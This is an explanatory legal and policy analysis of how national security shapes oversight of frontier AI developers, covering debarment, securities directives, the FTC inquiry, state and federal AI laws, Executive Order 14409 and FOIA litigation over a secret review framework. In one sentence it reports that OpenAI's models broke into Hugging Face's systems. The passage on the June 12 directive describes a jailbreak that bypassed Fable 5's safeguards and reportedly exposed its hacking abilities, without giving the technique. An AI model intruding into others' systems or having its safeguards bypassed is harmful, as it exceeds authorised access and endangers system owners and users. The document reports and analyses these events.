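Federal agencies can *debar* a dishonest contractor, which means excluding it from new contracts, usually for up to three years. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company, so officials may decide that the government is safer keeping the contractor. An agency head can make an exception for a "compelling reason". Pentagon rules give examples, such as when no one else can supply the product or when national defense requires continued dealings. Existing contracts can usually continue during debarment.

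The threat is more credible when the Pentagon has another supplier. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while competing with Lockheed to launch military satellites. It suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for about 20 months, though officials made exceptions during that time. It also took seven launches, worth about $1 billion, away from Boeing and gave most of them to Lockheed.

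The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic suggests that AI developers are more like Boeing in 2003 than like a sole supplier. That could change if one developer's models become much better than the others' or if the military builds important systems around a single model.

### Accounting rules and share sales

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 contains a little-known provision that lets officials excuse a company from a legal duty in advance. Public companies must keep accurate financial records and maintain controls over their accounting. Under section 13(b)(3), a company has no duty or liability under those requirements for something it does in cooperation with a federal agency on a national security matter, if it meets these conditions:

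- The agency's head has given the company a specific written directive, using authority from the president.
- The directive sets out the facts and circumstances it covers.
- The directive is less than a year old, or the agency has renewed it in writing.

In May 2006 President Bush gave the director of national intelligence authority to issue these directives. Each agency must send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary of its directives, but it does not have to publish one. Outsiders have no reliable way to count how often agencies use this power or to learn which companies have benefited.

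Suppose an intelligence agency pays a publicly traded AI developer $400 million for a secret system and wants to hide the payment. With a valid directive, the developer could record the money as ordinary subscription revenue without violating the record-keeping rules. But it could not tell investors that consumer subscriptions had grown by $400 million, because the directive would not exempt it from the law against securities fraud. If the contract was classified, an investor might still struggle to discover the deception or prove it in court.

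The exemption matters more as developers prepare to go public, because private companies generally do not have these duties. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public offering, and it published its registration statement on October 26. No public information indicates that Anthropic has received a directive. Separate securities rules keep classified information out of such filings, so investors may be unable to judge how much a developer earns from classified work or what risks that work carries.

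A company selling shares must also describe significant risks in its registration statement, including ones it might prefer to keep quiet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic listed its dispute with the Pentagon, possible export controls and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

### The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry

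The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices has no exemption for defense contractors. On September 30 the commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

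*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported in mid-October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was about 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

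On October 26 the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The commission planned to send demands to more organizations.

The commission subpoenaed OpenAI even though the company had an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Investigators may still be unable to obtain classified files, but most of what the commission requested concerns commercial products and the companies' own conduct.

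A subpoena is only an early step. The companies can ask the commission to narrow its demands, and if they refuse to comply, the commission must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. By late October it had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. Such inquiries often end in a settlement that requires a company to change its practices and accept outside assessments for years. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the settlement.

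Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Axios' request for comment when news of the investigation broke. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

Anthropic also warned in the filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," and that it might face enforcement that similar competitors did not. The company did not name President Trump or accuse the commission of bad faith. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning.

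There is some reason for suspicion. The testimony demand went out on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, after months of conflict with the administration. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025, which made it harder to regard the agency as independent. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had also accused AI companies of frightening the public to get regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies were sincere in seeking safety rules while also asking for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development.

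The public evidence does not establish that politics caused the commission's inquiry. The commission subpoenaed OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and the Hugging Face break-in alone would justify asking whether companies had described their safeguards honestly. Politics could still influence whom the commission pursues hardest and what it demands in a settlement.

The commission has also signaled that strategic concerns may limit its actions. *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, a Chinese-language account by 杨, reports that a senior official told the New York Post that the United States must stay ahead in AI and that the inquiry should not interfere with that goal. The official added that the commission was not asking the companies to stop or change anything at the investigation stage. In the Qualcomm case, the commission kept defending its order after other departments warned that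 it would weaken a leading American company. This time, the commission's own staff raised the concern before the investigation had produced any findings.

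## National security exemptions in AI laws and the push to override state rules

When an official enforces a law leniently, a successor can still enforce it strictly. Legislators can give companies more lasting relief by exempting security work from an AI law or by barring states from regulating AI developers. The exemptions written so far are fairly narrow and leave most of a developer's civilian business subject to the law. Federal bills to override state laws would affect that business directly, and supporters often argue that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China.

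### Exclusions in European law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems that companies sell or customers use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armed forces. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member governments.

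Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities." That wording would make it harder for an AI developer's critics to use an argument that worked against security agencies in *Privacy International* (2020). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telephone companies hand data to its intelligence agencies, because the companies were private.

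The word "exclusively" keeps most frontier models within the Act. If a developer offers a chatbot to the French public and uses the same model to build a targeting system for the French army, only the chatbot has to comply with the Act. If the police use the army's system to look for suspects, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply from the start.

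The Act also puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained a model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks. A developer that offers a model to the public still has these duties if it also sells the model to an army. A model built only for a defense ministry would probably be exempt, although Article 2(3) mentions only "systems", not models. The Act has no procedure for certifying that a purpose is exclusively military, so the developer and its customer would make the first judgment. A regulator who disagreed might have trouble getting evidence.

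The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a separate AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defense. Governments may also exclude AI activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. As written, this condition makes the security exemption weaker than the EU's. But the treaty binds governments, which can decide how far to apply its rules to private companies. The United States signed it in 2024, but a signature alone does not make it binding.

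### What California, New York and Illinois require

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and register with the state | Within 72 hours |
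| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Required |

The frameworks describe how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

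The law firm ZwillGen explains that California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws substantially identical to California's, so developers can probably withhold much the same information under those laws.

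In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticized these laws while they were still bills. If a competitor could copy a developer's new safety test just by knowing the basic idea, the developer could redact its whole description of the test, and the public could not tell whether the test was any good. Hattingh proposed forbidding trade secret redactions of anything the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and giving officials a procedure for contesting redactions.

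This would not affect national security redactions, which a developer with defense contracts could justify more easily. The developer would have good reason to redact instructions for getting past a model's bioweapon safeguards. It could also argue for redacting a poor test score because an enemy would learn something from it, even though the score might only be embarrassing.

Permissive rules may also become hard to tighten. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Hattingh warns that AI developers could similarly come to rely on the secrecy that today's laws allow, and then challenge a stricter law.

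California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. A person injured in an incident would probably have to sue and ask for the report in discovery.

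SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to reveal a failure on a classified network, the developer would not have to report that failure to California. It would still have to report the theft of its commercial model and publish its framework.

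### The December 2025 order and the Colorado suit

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state AI laws with a light national policy. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some federal broadband money to states that had them. It also called for a bill that would displace state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

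The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), her memo announcing it to employees, quotes the president's view that American leadership in AI promotes "national and economic security".

Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It required companies to guard against AI systems that treat people unfairly in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued to block the law on April 9, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit later that month. This appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026).

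The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not rely on national security or on any federal AI law. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one. The suit may have contributed, but legislators were already trying to amend the law when xAI sued.

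The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not concern race or sex. A challenger would have a stronger argument that the law forces companies to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. But California would have a better defense of SB 53, because safety test results are more factual and less politically charged than a definition of hate speech.

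### Why the president cannot displace state law alone

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order overrides state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because Congress had not made the ruling enforceable and the president could not do so alone.

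Creating the task force changed nobody's legal duties. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must grant an injunction. Until then, companies have to comply with the state law.

The order suggests arguing that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law setting housing standards for pigs whose pork is sold in the state, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside California.

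A foreign policy argument is more promising. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The law interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries to settle claims on such policies. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, so if a president agreed with foreign governments to handle AI incidents confidentially, a developer could argue that California's reporting duty interfered with the agreement. Without an agreement, a general wish to beat China is a much weaker basis for displacing a state law.

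Unlike the president, Congress can override state laws, either by stating which ones it is displacing or by regulating developers in a way that makes it impossible to comply with both federal and state law. But its law must regulate private parties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to pass laws. A bill that gave developers federal duties, or a federal right to operate without certain state rules, would therefore be legally safer than a bare ban on state legislation.

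### The bills in Congress

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

The 2026 bills include more concessions to supporters of state regulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The 269-page text would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would create federal duties to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo independent audits.

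The draft would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock argues that courts would look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk regulated slaughterhouses in practice, which federal law barred states from doing. A state rule that chatbots must not encourage children to hurt themselves could be displaced in the same way if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be displaced.

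In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing duties on developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this restriction is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Ordinary negligence suits should therefore survive, although the contractor defenses could still defeat some.

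The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and the word "new" could cause a lawsuit. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors clearly intend the ban to cover them, but judges usually start with the text. The clause has no expiry date, unlike the version in the June draft.

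Several of the bill's duties are stronger than the state ones. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a federally licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months. The developers could redact the published reports on grounds that include national security, but the attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction, with access to the full text if necessary. This is close to the procedure Hattingh wanted. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

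The bill would give the auditors, but not the developers, immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if the auditors had been careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they are outside the three areas.

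Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text in September, so it was unclear whether a victim could sue over a breach of the federal duty, or whether the override would apply to state injury claims. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

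### China and copyright in the companies' submissions

Developers asked for federal preemption before most of these bills existed. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its plan for AI. OpenAI and Google responded in March, and both tied their requests to competition with other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

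OpenAI proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on national security, giving it knowledge and access to models, in return for relief from the 781 AI bills that OpenAI counted in state legislatures. This exemption from state law would have covered the companies' civilian products too.

Both companies also asked the government to protect their use of copyrighted material for training. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost the protection of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

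No American court appears to have ruled for a developer in a copyright suit because of competition with China. A company could raise the argument in a fair use defense, since judges consider the public benefits of copying. But in the two best-known rulings of 2025, both from federal judges in San Francisco, the developers won on other grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost mainly because they had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books.

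The *Kadrey* judge did address a related argument, that the public would suffer if copyright law held AI back. He called it "ridiculous" to think that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, and he expected the companies to find a way to pay authors if they really needed the books.

Government work could also help a developer in a copyright suit. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, if a contractor copies a protected work for the government and with the government's authorization or consent, the copyright owner can sue only the United States, and only for money. A developer that trained a military model on copyrighted manuals at the Pentagon's request might use this rule. The rule would not cover the training of a commercial model that the Pentagon later bought.

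### Whether one federal rule would be better

The best argument for a single federal rule is that catastrophic AI risks are national and states are poorly equipped to handle them. Bullock points out that Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed audit standards. Auditors could compete to be the least demanding. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. A federal agency with expert staff, access to classified information and the power to write regulations could demand more.

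Without a federal law, the executive branch also tends to improvise. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings and allow a court challenge before a final suspension could last long. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 include no comparable process.

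Supporters also argue that uniform rules cost less. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the FRONTIER Act with "a fifty-state patchwork". Worry about a patchwork is reasonable given hundreds of different AI bills, but it is weaker for the three frontier laws, because their transparency duties are nearly the same and most frontier developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

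Abiri disputes the broader claim that America must give up regulation to beat China. That claim depends on deregulation producing a lasting lead, rules slowing companies down considerably, and faster development making the country safer. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so weakening safeguards to move faster would bring only a brief advantage. Well-designed rules can also encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and unregulated models could give attackers new tools for cyberattacks and bioweapons.

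The point about a lasting lead is persuasive, although the nine and two percent figures come from a ranking based on users' preferences, which is a poor measure of military value. Even a lead of a few months could be useful if it let American companies fix software flaws before an enemy found them. The evidence on investment is less convincing, because much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. If dangerous capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri says, American safeguards alone won't keep them from attackers, who could use a Chinese model instead.

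Abiri's argument is strong against the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules and replaced them with almost nothing, but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace three state laws with stricter federal duties. Bullock, who supports federal regulation, raises a better objection to broad preemption. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a ban on new state laws could leave the country with 2026 rules for far more powerful models.

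Federal control would also give more influence to the officials most likely to accept a security argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue developers for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect an important military supplier could file its own suit and settle it cheaply, and the state might be unable to resume its case.

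## The unpublished federal review of frontier models

The executive branch reviews new frontier models under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law that requires such a review. The order is public, but the detailed rules, the test that decides which models they cover, and the list of organizations that get early access are secret.

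### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its review on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is outside the review unless it is also good at hacking. The process has four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
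2. They set a threshold on that benchmark. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

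The 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

If the government finds a serious danger, the order gives officials no power to delay the release and does not require the developer to fix anything. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that disagrees with the NSA has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

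The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a dangerous model could escape review if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and the sensitive details they share could make federal systems a target for hackers.

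The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with several agencies to search for flaws, confirm them, and decide which to fix first. According to the announcement, GOLD EAGLE had already begun receiving reports. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the program's records. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the White House named no participating companies, terms of participation or legal authority for the program. The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies that report flaws, but the complaint points out that this is different from authorizing a clearinghouse.

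### The June 12 directive

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a much stronger power over releases. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed an export license to give any foreign national access to them, even a foreign employee working in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes threats of civil and criminal penalties. Protect Democracy's complaint says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

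Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

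*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives a more alarming account of what the government had heard. It relays reports that a US company had warned senior officials about the bypass, concerned that it gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

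The letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers several parts of this approach new. The department had previously tried to control a model's weights, the numbers a developer would have to copy to move the model elsewhere, but never the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

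Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government loosened the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

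Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company accused the government of going beyond what the 2018 law allows. That law exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion had to show that officials had gone beyond their legal powers altogether. The controls also ended a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide.

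Legion may be able to overcome the second obstacle. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the no-fly list after he sued, and the Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Legion could similarly argue that the Commerce Department might send another letter. No ruling in Legion's case appears to be public.

### How voluntary the review is

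The order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement is accurate, but it applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department issued the June 12 directive under export-control law, so the statement did not restrict it. A developer may legally refuse the review and release its model, but the department may still send it an export-control letter the same day.

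OpenAI's conduct suggests that developers take this possibility seriously. On June 26 the company said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) notes that no public order required this. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step", and Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

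*What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order actually established an involuntary licensing system. The commentary appeared two weeks after the Anthropic directive, when OpenAI's restrictions had just become known. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still described the arrangement as licensing in practice.

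There is some evidence against this view. A license normally permits its holder to do something, but Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks before launch and still received the directive, so cooperating did not guarantee that it could keep selling the model. The threat may also be weaker than it looked in June, since a judge might reject the department's novel reading of export law. But a developer would have to shut off its model or risk prosecution while it waited for a ruling, and most would probably prefer to give the government 30 days of access.

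The pressure falls mainly on companies that keep control of their models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a letter can't undo the release, and export rules generally do not cover freely available public software. The framework apparently does not cover these open models either, since Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code.

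### Who has seen the framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication.

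Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the White House withheld it for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason.

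Secrecy may also affect competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its next release around them, while a new competitor may not learn until late in development that the government expects to see its model before release. A security company that wants early access doesn't know how to qualify.

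### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis, the names of participating companies and records about GOLD EAGLE. It requested expedited processing because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury did not answer the request for expedited processing, according to the complaint.

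Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. It asked the court to order the offices to finish searching for the records by September 15 and to hand them over or justify withholding them by September 30. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, which were almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Almost the only new information was that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The two sides filed a joint report on September 15, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

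On October 30, the cyber director's office wrote on behalf of all four defendants that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the defendants refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and the attached index of withheld records.

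| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index alone shows that the government was approving trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before it finished the framework, and was still approving them in mid-September. The only record the government identified on its legal authority was a draft order written nine days before the president signed Executive Order 14409. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

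**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. The letter says releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges can read such records in private but usually defer to an official's explanation of the danger.

**Exemption 3** applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cites the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects threat information from public records requests when companies share it with the government. This is a puzzling basis for withholding a framework that the government wrote itself. Protect Democracy could argue that rules for reviewing models are neither signs of an attack nor a company's defensive measures.

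Exemption 4 covers confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. Officials say they chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A developer's full customer list is a good example of such information, but it is less clear that the exemption covers the government's own decision about which of those customers may have the model first.

**Exemption 5** covers internal documents that the government could keep out of a lawsuit, such as legal advice. The letter relies on the privileges for lawyers' advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president. The draft order seems to fit the exemption well. The final framework does not fit the deliberations privilege, which generally protects discussion before a decision but not the policy an agency then adopts.

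The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, but officials may have weakened their claim to it by sharing the framework with companies. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of November 6, and none appears to have followed since.

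### Whether the framework was classified

The government's use of Exemption 1 seems to conflict with what a White House official told Axios on August 3. Asked about the framework, the official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. The order supports that reading, since it makes the benchmark classified but contains no such provision for the framework.

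The remark is suggestive but not proof. The official spoke of unclassified "things" in general and may have been speaking loosely. The framework might also mix classified and unclassified material. If one page gave the threshold score, for example, officials could withhold that page under Exemption 1 and claim Exemption 5 for the rest. The letter says that no part of any record could reasonably be separated and released, but that doesn't mean every part is classified.

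It's also possible that officials classified the framework after August 3. Government rules allow them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if they have not officially made it public and a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge could ask when they classified the framework and who approved the decision.

The August 4 briefing is harder to reconcile with the letter than the official's remark is. The phrase "grave damage" resembles the test for top secret information, the highest of the three classification levels. If the framework was top secret when officials went over it with staff from about a dozen companies, everyone in the room should have had a high-level clearance. Officials may have shown the staff an unclassified summary. If they showed the full document, either it was not classified at the time or the government handled it carelessly.

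The briefing does not by itself entitle the public to see the framework. Judges in Washington generally order the government to release classified information because of an earlier disclosure only if that disclosure was official and made the same specific information public, and a private meeting with companies is not public.

### What secrecy does in court

Protect Democracy's complaint argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". For example, a small security company can't challenge a decision to deny it early access to a model if it never learns that it was considered. Even if it finds out, it can't show that officials misapplied their criteria without knowing what the criteria are.

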